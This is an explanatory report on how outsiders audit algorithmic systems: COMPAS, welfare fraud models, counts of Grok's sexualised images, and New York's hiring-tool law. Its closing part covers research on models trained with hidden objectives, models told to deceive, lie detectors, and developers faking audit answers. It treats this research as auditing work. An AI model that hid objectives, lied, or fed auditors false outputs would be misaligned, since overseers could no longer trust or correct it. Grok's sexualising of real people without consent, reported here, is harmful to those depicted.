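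| Medium or high score, among those with no new arrest | 45% | 23% |
| Low score, among those with a new arrest | 28% | 48% |
| New arrest, among those with a medium or high score | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica concluded that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants because those who were not arrested again were nearly twice as likely as their white counterparts to have a medium or high score. Northpointe replied that the test was unbiased because it was equally predictive for both groups. A medium or high score meant about a 60 percent chance of a new arrest whether the defendant was Black or white.

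Northpointe also found a fault in the reporters' data. ProPublica conceded in its *Technical Response to Northpointe* that four of 10,985 defendants had overlapping time periods in one analysis, but said that removing them did not change the result.

### Why both sides could be right

The dispute led to proofs that a tool generally cannot satisfy both ideas of fairness at once. *ProPublica’s COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) credits them to Chouldechova (2016) and to Kleinberg and colleagues (2018). A short version needs only four quantities for each group:

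- *r* is the share of the group that reoffends.
- *M* is the share of reoffenders whom the tool misses.
- *P* is the share of flagged people who reoffend.
- *W* is the share of non-reoffenders whom the tool wrongly flags.

The tool correctly flags a fraction *r*(1 − *M*) of the group. Since a share *P* of all flagged people reoffend, the wrongly flagged must be *r*(1 − *M*)(1 − *P*)/*P* of the group. Dividing by the non-reoffenders, who are 1 − *r* of the group, gives

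*W* = [*r*/(1 − *r*)] × (1 − *M*) × (1 − *P*)/*P*.

If two groups have the same *P* and the same *M* but different values of *r*, their values of *W* must differ, unless the tool never flags anyone wrongly or never flags anyone at all.

Suppose a tool is used on two groups of 1,000 people. In each group, it flags 60 percent of those who reoffend, and 60 percent of the people it flags reoffend. In the first group, 500 people reoffend. The tool flags 300 of them and 200 others, so it wrongly flags 200 of the 500 non-reoffenders, or 40 percent. In the second group, 400 people reoffend. The tool flags 240 of them and 160 others, so it wrongly flags 160 of the 600 non-reoffenders, or 27 percent.

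The same formula can be used to estimate roughly how much of the gap in Broward County came from the different arrest rates. If COMPAS had had the same *P* and *M* for white defendants as for Black defendants, it would have wrongly flagged about 27 percent of white defendants. That is still far below 45 percent, so most of the gap would have remained.

COMPAS could still be biased, because both sides measured reoffending by arrests. If police arrest Black people more readily for the same conduct, the difference in *r* is partly a product of bias. ProPublica's figures showed the public for the first time who bore the errors. More data would not have settled whether a court should accept that distribution.

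### Welfare scores in Rotterdam and Sweden

For *Inside the Suspicion Machine* (2023), the nonprofit newsroom Lighthouse Reports and the magazine *WIRED* gained much more access to a system. Rotterdam had used a model to rank about 30,000 welfare recipients by their supposed risk of fraud, based on 315 pieces of information about each person. The journalists obtained the model itself through freedom-of-information requests. The city also released, apparently by mistake, data on the 12,707 past cases it had used to train the model.

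The journalists had the model on their own computers, so they could change one characteristic of an imaginary person and see how the score changed, as often as they liked and at almost no cost. Being a woman, having children and speaking poor Dutch tended to raise the score. Rotterdam had already stopped using the model in 2021, after its own audit office warned of biased results.

Sweden's social insurance agency refused to release details of the system that picked parents for fraud checks when they claimed benefits for staying home with a sick child. Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper *Svenska Dagbladet* instead got data from the inspectorate that supervises the agency. The data covered about 6,000 people investigated in 2017. The system had chosen about 5,000 of them, and the agency had picked about 1,000 at random.

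The random group was especially valuable. If investigators check only the people an algorithm flags, nobody learns how many of the others made the same mistakes, so an outsider cannot tell a biased system from an accurate one. The journalists found that the system disproportionately flagged women, people with foreign backgrounds, low earners and people without a degree. Amnesty International, which supported the analysis, called on the agency in November 2024 to stop using the system. The agency said it complied with Swedish law.

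In both countries, a public body held the records and a law gave outsiders some claim to them. A private company that scores job applicants for other private companies usually has no legal duty to share its records with outsiders. Outsiders may then depend on leaks, which can reveal things no request or test would have found but usually show only what the insider chose or managed to copy. For instance, *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) describes leaked documents suggesting that the safety team for the chatbot Grok had only two or three people for most of 2025.

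### Counting Grok's images

Grok has an account on the social network X, and both belong to the same company. In late December 2025, users began replying to photographs of women and children and asking Grok to alter the images to show them undressed or in bikinis. Grok posted the results publicly, so researchers could count them by scraping, or using a program to collect public posts.

AI Forensics, a European campaign and research group, published the first large count on 5 January 2026. *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026) describes how the group collected 20,000 of Grok's images without filtering for content and used one of Google's AI models to classify them. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), which campaigns against online abuse, drew a random sample of 20,000 images from an estimated 4.6 million. *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman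 and Thompson, 2026) compares the *New York Times*'s own estimate with the CCDH's.

| Who counted | Dates of the images | Images classified | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Forensics | 25 December to 1 January | 20,000 | 53% showed people in minimal clothing |
| CCDH | 29 December to 8 January | 20,000 | 65% sexualised, or about 3 million in total |
| *New York Times* | 1 to 7 January | 525,000 | At least 41% sexualised images of women, or 1.8 million over nine days |

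The percentages measure different things. The newspaper counted only women and aimed to be conservative, while the CCDH included men and children and counted underwear, swimwear and sexual poses as sexualised. The sampling dates also matter because Grok's output surged after 31 December, when Elon Musk shared a Grok-made picture of himself in a bikini. Grok posted about 312,000 images in the nine days before that date and 4.4 million in the nine days after. AI Forensics sampled mostly from before the surge.

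A separate researcher, Genevieve Oh, counted about 6,700 sexually suggestive or "nudifying" images an hour over one day, according to Bloomberg's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026). The newspaper's estimate works out to about 8,300 an hour and the CCDH's to about 11,400. The three estimates agree fairly closely, given their different definitions and dates.

### How far off the counts could be

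Sampling error barely affects the CCDH's main figure. The CCDH classed 12,995 of the 20,000 images it sampled as sexualised, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. With a random sample that large, the true share should lie within one percentage point of 65 percent.

The estimate for children is much less precise because it is based on only 101 images. Each image in the sample stands for about 230 on X, which gives the CCDH's total of just over 23,000. With sampling error alone, the true number could be anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000.

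Classification errors are harder to bound. Red Hot Cyber reported that the CCDH used an OpenAI model with an F1 score of 95 percent. This score combines the share of flagged images that are truly sexualised with the share of sexualised images that the model finds. People also checked every image the model had identified as showing a child. This removed false alarms but could not recover children the model had taken for adults, so the figure for children may be too low.

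AI Forensics checked its classifier by reviewing 100 images by hand and found proportions similar to the classifier's. A check of that size can be off by about ten percentage points in either direction, so it would reveal only large errors. Bouchaud also warns that the collection was not exhaustive and shouldn't be generalised from. The classifier labelled 2 percent of the images as showing people aged 18 or younger, many of them in ordinary clothes. Bouchaud examined these images one by one and found 30 of girls or young women in minimal clothing.

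None of this shows how many images were illegal. Vergnolle describes the CCDH's 23,000 images as child sexual abuse material, but the CCDH counted sexualised images of children, a broader category. Australia's online safety regulator said in January that the examples involving children it had reviewed so far did not meet the legal threshold there. Watchdogs also cannot tell from an image whether the adult in it agreed to the edit, although AI Forensics found that 95 percent of the posts calling on Grok were replies, nearly all of them to someone else's post.

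Repeating the count let AI Forensics check whether X's changes had worked. Its *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026) reports that the share of images showing people in minimal clothing had fallen from about half to under 10 percent by 13 and 14 January. Scraping X alone would have suggested that the problem was nearly over, because it would have missed Grok's own website and app, where outputs are private by default. There the group found far more explicit material, including full nudity, in about 2,000 user conversations.

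Platforms can also obstruct scraping. X blocked AlgorithmWatch's research into sexualised images, according to Marsh, the campaign group's head of tech research, in *Sexualized images on X*. X also sued the CCDH in 2023 over an earlier collection of data from the platform. A court dismissed the case, but an appeal was pending in January 2026. EU law gives some researchers a right to platform data, but using that right is slower than running a scraper.

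### What officials did about Grok

Governments reacted within days. On 2 January, India sent X a formal notice and French authorities opened an investigation. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok, and Malaysia restored access on 23 January after X added safeguards, according to Cyprus Mail's *Grok faces global scrutiny for sexualised AI deepfakes* (2026). Ofcom, the British media regulator, began investigating X on 12 January, and the European Commission followed on 26 January. In February, French investigators raided X's Paris office and the Irish data protection authority opened a case.

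X limited image generation to paying users around 9 January, and a few days later said it had blocked edits that put real people in revealing clothing. The CCDH and *New York Times* estimates cannot have prompted these changes, because they came out only on 22 January. They mainly established the scale of the problem. The AI Forensics count came early enough to have contributed, but X may also have been responding to the images themselves, which anyone on the site could see, and to protests from the women in them.

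Outside counts also gave regulators something to compare with what X itself reported. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, very large platforms must assess and reduce the risks their services create. Vergnolle found that none of X's three published annual risk reports assessed Grok, and that one rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a low risk.

The investigations have moved much more slowly than the first reactions. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) reports that Ofcom was starting to decide in October 2026 whether X had broken the law. It also cites a Reuters finding that Grok still made sexualised images of people after users had said the subjects did not consent. The Commission's case was still open in early December. By then the EU's ban on AI that creates such images had taken effect, though the European Parliament explained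 that it exempts systems with adequate safeguards.

### The conditions for outside detection

Outside watchdogs can estimate how often a system does harm by dividing the number of harmful outputs by the number they examined. To do this, they have to see the outputs, tell which ones are harmful, and collect enough of them before the system changes. Methods that rely on the people affected also work only if those people know that AI was involved.

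Anyone could see Grok's images on X, but not its private conversations. Usually only the recruiter sees a hiring tool's scores. If the tool ranks older applicants slightly lower but the recruiter still interviews a few of them, an outsider may see nothing unusual.

To tell harmful output from harmless output, auditors need a known right answer or a comparison group. Researchers who audited facial-analysis software had the right answers because they already knew whom each photograph showed. ProPublica had both, since it could look up new arrests and compare Black defendants with white defendants. For some harms, auditors have neither. If a hiring tool rejects good candidates of every background equally often, its selection rates look fair, and nobody learns how well the rejected candidates would have done because they are never hired.

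Even a large bias can go undetected in a small sample. An employer with 100 applicants from each of two groups might select ten of one and eight of the other by chance. A watchdog would face the same problem with a town that scores 300 welfare claims a year, even if it obtained every record. Pooling records from many employers or towns might help, provided they all use the same tool.

The tests would also have to use the same version of the system. If a researcher takes six months to send 3,200 applications for each group and the developer replaces the model halfway through, the result averages the behavior of two models. A faulty update that lasts a weekend may be gone before anyone starts testing. Running a small, fixed set of tests every day is a better way to detect such changes, though it will miss rare failures.

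A landlord may reject a tenant because of an AI-generated score that the tenant never hears about. A tenant who doesn't know about the score won't complain about the AI or donate records. Laws can help by requiring notice, as New York's hiring law does. Outsiders can then check whether companies comply, as students did by searching employers' websites. Without notice, researchers can still send paired applications, but they first have to guess which landlords use the tool.

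## One hiring law in New York checked by four kinds of monitor

The students were looking for documents that New York City's Local Law 144 requires from employers that use automated hiring or promotion tools. Private auditors, the city's consumer agency and the State Comptroller have also examined how employers follow this law, so the law is a useful case for comparing monitors.

The city has enforced the law since 5 July 2023. An employer that uses a covered tool must commission a yearly bias audit, post a summary of the results on its website, and notify applicants. The audit compares results by sex, by race and ethnicity, and by combinations of the two, but not by age or disability. DCWP, the city's consumer agency, can seek penalties of $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

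Local Law 144 sets no limit on bias. An employer whose tool selects one group at half the rate of another complies with it by posting the figure and notifying applicants, although other discrimination laws still apply. Monitors could therefore enforce the law only against missing or faulty audits and notices. According to *Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024), the theory was that applicants would use the results to decide where to apply, and employers would move to fairer tools to protect their reputations.

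### Why a missing audit proves little

The law covers a tool only if it "substantially assists" or replaces human judgement. Under the city's rules, this means the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions.

Suppose two employers buy the same program. One bases 60 percent of its decision on the program's score and 40 percent on experience, and the other does the reverse. Only the first has to commission an audit. An applicant can't see these weights, and each employer decides for itself whether the law applies. Groves and colleagues interviewed 16 experts and practitioners and concluded that industry lobbying had narrowed the law's definition so far that most companies considered their tools exempt.

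*Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "null compliance" for the resulting uncertainty. An employer with no visible audit on its website might not use such a tool, might have decided its tool is exempt, or might have put the audit where nobody can find it. It might also be waiting for an auditor, be unaware of the law, or be hiding a bad result. If the notice is missing, the employer might have emailed it to applicants. Some of these explanations involve violations and others don't, but an outsider can't tell which one applies.

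### What the private auditors could measure

Only private auditors had the job of comparing how a tool treated different groups of applicants. They needed data from the employer or the tool's vendor to calculate the impact ratios. Cen and Alur (2024) point out in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that the city's rules largely let the auditor decide how to get access and what evidence to collect.

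Getting the data was often the hardest part of an audit. *Code & conduct* (Groves 2024) quotes an auditor who had to be "kind of aggressive" with a vendor. Many employers had not recorded applicants' sex or race. One employer assumed that half its applicants were women and used that split to calculate all its selection rates. Some auditors guessed people's sex and ethnicity from their names, which the city does not allow.

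Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, collected every published audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. They found 116 audits in 44 reports, and 83 percent of the audits were missing race or sex data for some applicants. In several audits, applicants with missing data far outnumbered those with data.

Missing data can greatly change a result. Suppose a tool selects 50 percent of the most-selected group and 450 of 1,000 Black applicants, for an impact ratio of 0.9. It has also screened 300 people whose race nobody recorded. If all 300 were Black and the tool rejected every one, the selection rate for Black applicants would be 450/1,300, or 35 percent, and the ratio would be 0.69. If the tool selected all of them, the ratio would be 1.15.

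Gerchick and colleagues made this calculation for the published audits and found that 70 percent of the ratios could have been below the 0.8 warning line. They agree that the missing applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. When they assumed these applicants had the same mix of backgrounds as everyone else, the share fell to 28 percent, which is still a lot of uncertainty for a document meant to inform applicants.

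Wright and colleagues found that only 9 of the 386 ratios in 13 different reports from the law's first months were below 0.8, while Gerchick and colleagues found at least one such ratio in 53 percent of audits. The two findings are compatible because a full audit has about 23 ratios, counting all the combinations of sex and race. If each ratio independently had a 9 in 386 chance of being low, about 42 percent of audits would contain at least one low ratio. Some low ratios will also occur by chance because the groups are small, so a single one is weak evidence against a tool.

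Some audits provided almost no information about the tool in use. When an employer has too little real data, the auditor may use test data, as happened in about 16 percent of the reports. In one case, the auditor created applicants' scores with a random number generator. Random scores will show little bias in a large sample, no matter how the real tool treats people.

Auditors may also pool data from several employers that use the same tool. Reports posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington appeared to share some underlying results. Pooling gives larger samples but can hide what happens at an employer that sets an unusually high cut-off.

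Auditing firms have criticised the required measures too. For a tool that scores applicants, the auditor counts how many people in each group score above the median. If two groups are the same size and half of each scores above the median, the impact ratio is a perfect 1. But the employer might interview only the top tenth of applicants, which could include 15 percent of one group and 5 percent of the other. The ratio that matters to applicants, that of interview rates, would then be 0.33. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023), who worked at the auditing firm Holistic AI, warned in *Local Law 144* before enforcement began that the median measure could not reliably detect bias.

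### What 155 students found

Wright and colleagues had 155 Cornell University students search for audits and notices as a job applicant might. Each student first looked up one employer and then three more, spending up to 30 minutes on each. The researchers checked what the students had found and emailed the employers to ask what the search had missed.

The search found 18 audit reports and 13 notices among 391 employers. Of the 267 of them that had vacancies in New York City at the time, 14 had posted an audit report and 12 had posted a notice.

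Students often gave up after clicking through 17 to 19 pages. Some employers put the documents in a website footer or among privacy policies, and only 31 percent of the records that students identified as possible audits were audits. The students had an hour's training in what to look for, so an ordinary applicant would probably do worse.

These figures can't be used to calculate a violation rate, because nobody knows how many of the 391 employers used a tool the law covers. Of the 26 employers that answered the emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One said it had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York City in order to comply. That change benefits applicants only if the recruiters who replaced the software are fairer.

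The sample was also unusual because it came mainly from employers that hire Cornell graduates, along with large internship providers and some employers the researchers already knew had published audits. Since the students did not apply for jobs, they could not see notices that employers sent only to applicants.

The search showed that the law had failed to give most applicants usable information. It also produced an archive that officials later used.

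### Waiting for complaints

DCWP relied mainly on complaints, citing limited resources. It received only two about automated hiring tools in the period the State Comptroller later audited, according to Hoodline (2026), a local news site.

An employer that breaks the law by sending no notice also keeps applicants from learning that they have something to complain about. Applicants are most likely to know about a tool when the employer has obeyed the notice requirement.

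This could produce few complaints. As a hypothetical example, suppose an employer violates the law and rejects 10,000 people. If one in 20 learns that software screened the application, one in ten of those has heard of the law, and one in five of those complains, there will be ten complaints.

Even then, the complaint has to reach the right office. The Comptroller's staff called the city's 311 line posing as applicants with complaints about hiring tools, and 75 percent of their calls never reached DCWP, according to the law firm DLA Piper's account of the audit, *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the city told one caller to take the complaint to the employer.

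If three-quarters of real complaints also failed to get through, two or three of the ten in the example would arrive. Fixing the phone line would let all ten through. But if every applicant knew about the software, 50 complaints would arrive even on the faulty line. Better notice would therefore help more than better call handling, though the city needs both.

DCWP told the Comptroller that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. Receiving only two complaints is weak evidence for that view, because a system like this would produce very few whether violations were rare or common.

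### The Comptroller's second look

State Comptroller Thomas DiNapoli's office published its audit of DCWP on 2 December 2025, covering July 2023 to June 2025. In the audit's most informative test, the Comptroller's staff rechecked 32 companies whose published bias audits DCWP had already reviewed. DCWP had found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations.

According to Timko and Schmidt, the problems concerned the quality of the bias audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and how companies had posted the results. Both work for DCI Consulting, which sells these audits, so they have an interest in stricter enforcement. DLA Piper gives the same totals.

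The two offices examined the same companies, so the gap probably comes more from how carefully they read the audits than from which companies they chose. DCWP had a formal workbook for such reviews and could have consulted the city's technology office, but DLA Piper reports that it did not use the workbook or consult the office. If all 17 problems were genuine and DCWP's single finding was among them, its chance of detecting a violation, *d* in the deterrence condition, was about 6 percent. That is roughly the worst case, since the 17 are potential violations and nobody has ruled on them.

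Work by students and campaigners made this comparison possible. DCWP took the names of the 32 companies from publications by Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union, whose staff had spent hundreds of hours with other researchers tracking down audits. The law does not require employers to send their audits to the city, and DCWP kept no public register of them.

This also means that all 32 companies had published something. The list could not have included an employer that used a covered tool, commissioned no audit and told nobody. Neither DCWP's count of one problem nor the Comptroller's count of 17 shows how common that kind of violation is.

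### Comparing the four

| Monitor | What it could see | What it could establish | What it could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private auditors | Applicants' results, where the client or vendor supplied them | Differences between groups | Report to the client |
| Students and researchers | Public websites and published audits | Which documents employers had posted, and faults in them | Publish the findings |
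| DCWP | Complaints, published audits, and company records if it demanded them | Violations of the law | Seek penalties |
| State Comptroller | DCWP's procedures and the audits it had reviewed | Weak enforcement and potential violations | Recommend changes to DCWP |

The auditors with the best view of bias could not make a client act on an audit or even publish it. Several said in interviews that clients had paid for an audit and then kept it private. DCWP could seek penalties but seldom looked for violations. Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action when they published in 2025, and the Comptroller's staff described such actions as rare.

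An employer with a bad result has good reason to hide it. Posting a ratio of 0.6 could help a rejected applicant sue. Hiding it costs at most $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, if the city counts it as one continuing violation. If the chance of paying the full year's penalty is 1 percent, the expected cost is $5,475, which would cover little of the legal fees in a lawsuit. Wright and colleagues found one employer that had taken down a report with ratios below 0.8, though they could not learn why. Published audits therefore probably make hiring tools look fairer than they are.

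Wright and colleagues thought that the law gave DCWP no power to investigate without a complaint. According to Timko and Schmidt, the Comptroller's staff concluded that the law did allow proactive enforcement. The staff's reading seems more likely to be right, because DCWP attributed its approach to a lack of resources rather than a lack of authority.

The four monitors can't fairly be ranked by how many problems each found. The students searched in the autumn of 2023, when the law was a few months old and auditors were scarce, whereas the Comptroller covered two years. The monitors also looked at different sets of employers and counted different things. Only DCWP and the Comptroller examined the same companies for the same purpose.

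No one assigned monitors to employers at random either, as Olken did with villages. Employers that posted audits may have differed from the rest in many ways, including in how fair their tools were. These comparisons therefore can't show whether an employer behaves better when it expects a check by students, an auditor or a city inspector.

The students and the Comptroller checked for documents and for faults in them, much as Indonesia's official auditors checked receipts, but did not measure discrimination. The private auditors came closer to measuring it with their impact ratios, but the missing data and the use of test data make those ratios hard to trust. It is still unknown whether Local Law 144 has made hiring in New York fairer.

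### What the city changed in 2026

DCWP accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised clearer instructions for complaints, better training and record-keeping, and more use of the city's technical experts. It also agreed to interview employers and ask for demonstrations of their tools where appropriate.

However, the agency declined to study why complaints were so rare or to set up a process for finding violations without them. It would not commit to fully investigating the potential violations the Comptroller had identified, though it said it might review some. The promised changes would therefore improve how the agency handles complaints but would not address the main reason it receives so few.

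Sam Levine, a former head of consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, became the agency's commissioner early in 2026. *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a warning to clients from the law firm WilmerHale, describes a larger budget, more staff and a new research and analytics division. It lists pricing, subscriptions and algorithmic decision-making among Levine's early priorities, and advises companies to inventory their automated hiring tools. In the autumn, Levine set out a strategy for AI that emphasised enforcing existing laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections*.

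In 2026 the New York City Council also passed *Local Law No. 25*, which orders a study of how algorithmic and hiring tools affect employees. Hoodline reported in May on a bill for an office that would run an online complaint portal, educate the public and recommend enforcement. A portal would fix the problem of misrouted calls, and public education might help more people recognise a violation, but applicants who never learn that software was involved would still have no reason to use the portal.

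DCWP could learn more by questioning employers that have published nothing. WilmerHale notes that the commissioner has subpoena power, so the agency could require a random sample of large employers to disclose which tools they use and how much weight recruiters give to the scores. Students can't compel these answers, which would help distinguish exempt employers from those breaking the law.

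## How much access an auditor needs, and who grants it

How much access an auditor needs depends on what the auditor is trying to establish. If New York's consumer agency subpoenaed an employer for last year's scores and decisions, it could learn whether the hiring tool passed fewer applicants from one group, but not why.

### What each level of access shows

An auditor with black-box access can see only a system's inputs and outputs. Some auditors get an intermediate level of access, which might include the probabilities a model assigns to its possible answers. White-box access also shows the system's internal workings. In most advanced AI systems, which are neural networks, these include weights, the numbers fixed by training, and activations. An input passes through a series of layers, and each layer uses its weights to turn the numbers it receives into new numbers, which are the activations.

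| What the auditor gets | What it can establish | Example from a hiring tool |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs | How the system responds to the auditor's own inputs | Whether changing a name changes the decision |
| Probabilities or raw scores | How close each decision was | Whether rejected women missed the cut-off by more than rejected men |
| Activations | What information the model has derived from an input | Whether an applicant's sex can be read from the model's internal numbers |
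| Weights | How the model behaves after the auditor alters or retrains it | Whether a correction for bias survives further training |
| Training data | Where a fault may have started | Whether most of the past hires in the data were men |
| Logs | What the system did to real people | Last year's selection rates for each group |
| Documents | What the company tested, found and decided | Whether it knew of a bias before it sold the tool |
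| Staff | What nobody wrote down | Whether a manager overruled an engineer who objected |

Deeper technical access is not always more useful. An auditor who wants to know how many women a tool rejected last year needs the logs, and the weights would be no help. Activations are also hard to interpret. If an auditor can read applicants' sex from them, the model has picked up that information but may not use it in the decision.

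### The argument for looking inside

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) made the best-known case for deeper access in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. An auditor who can only send inputs and see outputs has to look for failures by trial and error, and a language model accepts far more inputs than anyone could try. With the weights, the auditor can calculate which change to an input would push the output furthest towards a failure, so the search is much faster. The auditor can also train the model a little further to see whether the developer has removed a dangerous ability or only suppressed it. Casper and colleagues also want auditors to have documents, code and the developer's test results, because these help auditors decide where to look.

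For *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to have a hidden objective and challenged four teams to find it. The three teams with access to the weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only query the model, failed. This suggests that auditors benefit from more than query access, but one team's failure could be bad luck, and the contest doesn't show whether the weights or the training data made the difference.

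*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) measures how much each extra piece of access helps an auditor, compared with more queries or computing power. The researchers trained small neural networks to act as auditors. Each network received some information about a target model and had to work out something the researchers already knew, such as the size of the target's bias.

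The researchers varied how much of the target the auditing network could see, how many queries it could make, and how large it was, with size representing the auditor's computing power. They ran every combination 64 times and looked for combinations that did equally well, since these show when an auditor can use more of one resource to make up for having less of another.

### Estimating a fairness gap

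In the first task, the auditing network had to estimate a fairness gap, the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups:

gap = |average prediction for group A − average prediction for group B|.

Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 simple models with gaps of different sizes and gave the auditing network 4 to 100 queries per estimate. Enlarging the network reduced its average error by 0.02 to 0.10, depending on the number of queries. For networks of at least moderate size, more queries reduced the error by 0.04 to 0.10. Access to the audited model's internal layers reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. An error of 0.10 could make a true gap of 0.20 look like 0.10 or 0.30.

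The result makes sense because the gap is a difference between two averages of the model's outputs. The outputs contain the information the auditor needs, and the hard part is getting enough of them, as it is for researchers who send paired job applications.

### Catching a developer that fakes its answers

The second task was to detect cheating. When the auditor asked about one input, the developer sometimes returned the model's response to another. The substitute input was as close as possible to the original but led to the opposite decision. A hiring company could cheat like this by answering a question about a rejected woman with the result for a very similar man who had passed.

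Goyal and colleagues scored the auditor by the chance that it would rate a random faked response as more suspicious than a random honest one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When the auditor saw only outputs, the score stayed at about 0.50 no matter how many queries it made or how large its network was. Access to the raw number behind each decision raised the score by 0.08 on average. Adding the layer nearest the output raised it by another 0.06, then the middle layer by almost nothing, and the layer nearest the input by 0.05.

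Those gains bring the average to only about 0.69, so an auditor who could see every layer would still often be wrong. The best combinations of resources did better. Goyal and colleagues expect access to help because a developer would find it harder to fake several layers of activations than a single yes-or-no answer.

A real auditor could also send the same applications through an ordinary customer's account and compare the results with the ones the developer supplied, an option the experiment left out. If the tool normally gives consistent answers, a mismatch would expose the cheating from outputs alone.

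### Detecting lies

For the third task, Goyal and colleagues used four openly available language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters, a measure of size. In each test conversation, a user asked whether a statement was true, and the model had a separate instruction either to answer truthfully or to deceive. The auditing network received the question and the reply but not the instruction. The scores below work as before, with lies in place of faked responses.

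| What the auditor could see | 100 transcripts | 3,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| No internal layers | About 0.73 | 0.90 |
| One internal layer | 0.92 | 0.98 |

Giving the auditor access to one internal layer raised its score slightly more than giving it thirty times as many transcripts. Each further layer added 0.01 or less to the score, and making the auditing network 25 times as large added at most 0.035. These figures are averages, and results differed widely between models. With only the text of the replies, the auditor scored 0.78 on the Mistral model and 0.91 on Gemma. On Mistral, more transcripts could make up for the missing layers.

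The auditor without access to the model's internal layers was also weaker than it needed to be, because it couldn't look anything up. A reply counted as a lie only if the model had been told to deceive and wrongly answered a question it normally gets right, so an auditor who checked the facts could have caught most of these lies from the text. Goyal and colleagues acknowledge that other methods might do better with the same resources.

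With full access and all the transcripts, the auditor averaged 0.99 on the kind of lie it had trained on but only 0.67 on new kinds. In one new kind, the model falsely denied knowing something when a user had stated a harmful purpose. In another, the model chose a different answer from the one it gave under neutral conditions, and the auditor scored 0.49 on Llama and 0.47 on Mistral, about the same as guessing. Extra transcripts usually made the results on new lies slightly worse. The auditor had probably learned to recognise the effects of an instruction to deceive, which the new lies did not always involve.

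Even a good lie detector would usually give an auditor leads rather than proof. Suppose it catches 90 percent of lies and wrongly flags 5 percent of honest replies, and one reply in 1,000 is a lie. Out of a million replies, it would flag 900 lies and about 50,000 honest replies, so fewer than 2 percent of the flagged replies would be lies.

### How far these results go

The models in the first two tasks were tiny, with five numbers as input and three small internal layers, and the researchers trained them on artificial data. A tool that reads whole résumés can be unfair in many more ways than an average gap between two groups. The language models were realistic in size, but Goyal and colleagues tested them on a single objective with benchmark data. Their charts of how one resource can replace another also show the best of 64 runs, so they overstate how well an auditor would typically do.

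The results count against a general rule that more access makes a better audit. An auditor who can get plenty of outputs can estimate a fairness gap from them alone, though outputs may be nearly useless if the company is faking them. The experiments do not refute Casper and colleagues, whose main argument for access to the weights concerned rare failures and hidden abilities. None of the three tasks involved either, and the auditing networks never received weights, training data, logs or documents.

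Goyal and colleagues therefore want regulators to specify access, data and computing power together for each kind of audit. A hiring law written this way might give auditors no access to the developer's model weights but require employers to record the sex and race of enough applicants for an audit. New York's auditors often lacked that data.

### Access that the law requires

Researchers can give a simulated auditor any access they like, but a real auditor needs the company's permission or a law that requires the company to grant access. The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission demand access to a general-purpose model, including its source code, to evaluate it. The British and American government testers have no such power. In September 2026, Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to a leading British safety institute, according to Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review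 amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026).

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act also gives outside researchers a legal right to data from online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. It therefore covers X, where Grok posted its images, but not a company that sells hiring software to employers. Researchers, including those at non-profit groups, can ask for data that is already public on the platform, but they must apply to a national regulator for data that only the platform holds.

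Detailed rules for these applications took effect on 29 October 2025. An applicant has to belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose the project's funding, protect the data and publish the results free of charge. The project must help people understand certain risks to society in the EU, or assess what platforms do about them. If the regulator approves, it sends the platform a formal request.

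The platform then has 15 days to ask for a change. It can do so only if it does not have the data, or if sharing them would create serious risks for security or for confidential information such as trade secrets. It must propose another way to provide access, and the regulator decides.

A platform that runs its own research programme can choose researchers who are unlikely to embarrass it. Under Article 40, it chooses neither the researchers nor the questions, but most journalists and campaigners do not qualify for access to the non-public data.

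Researchers have been able to request non-public data for little more than a year, and the main disputes so far have been about public data. In October 2025 the Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had made researchers follow burdensome procedures, which often left them with partial or unreliable data. In December 2025, two years after opening the case, it fined X €120 million for three breaches of the Act. One was obstructing researchers, partly through terms of service that barred them from scraping public posts. Within weeks of the fine, watchdogs were scraping X to count images generated by Grok.

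### Testing without permission

Outsiders can test many AI systems without asking for permission, but they may break the terms of service, which often forbid attempts to bypass a model's safeguards. Safety testers have to make such attempts. Midjourney suspended the accounts of Reid Southen, a film artist who had shown that its image generator could reproduce scenes from well-known films. X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate over the group's data collection.

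In the United States, breaking a website's terms for research is probably not a crime. In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), a federal court held that academics would not violate the main federal anti-hacking law by using fake profiles to test job sites for discrimination, even though the sites' terms prohibited such profiles. A site could still close the accounts or sue for breach of contract, and a small research group may not be able to afford to defend itself, even if it would win.

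In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) ask AI companies to promise not to sue researchers who test in good faith and follow accepted rules for reporting flaws, and not to suspend their accounts. They suggest that independent bodies such as universities could help decide which researchers deserve this protection.

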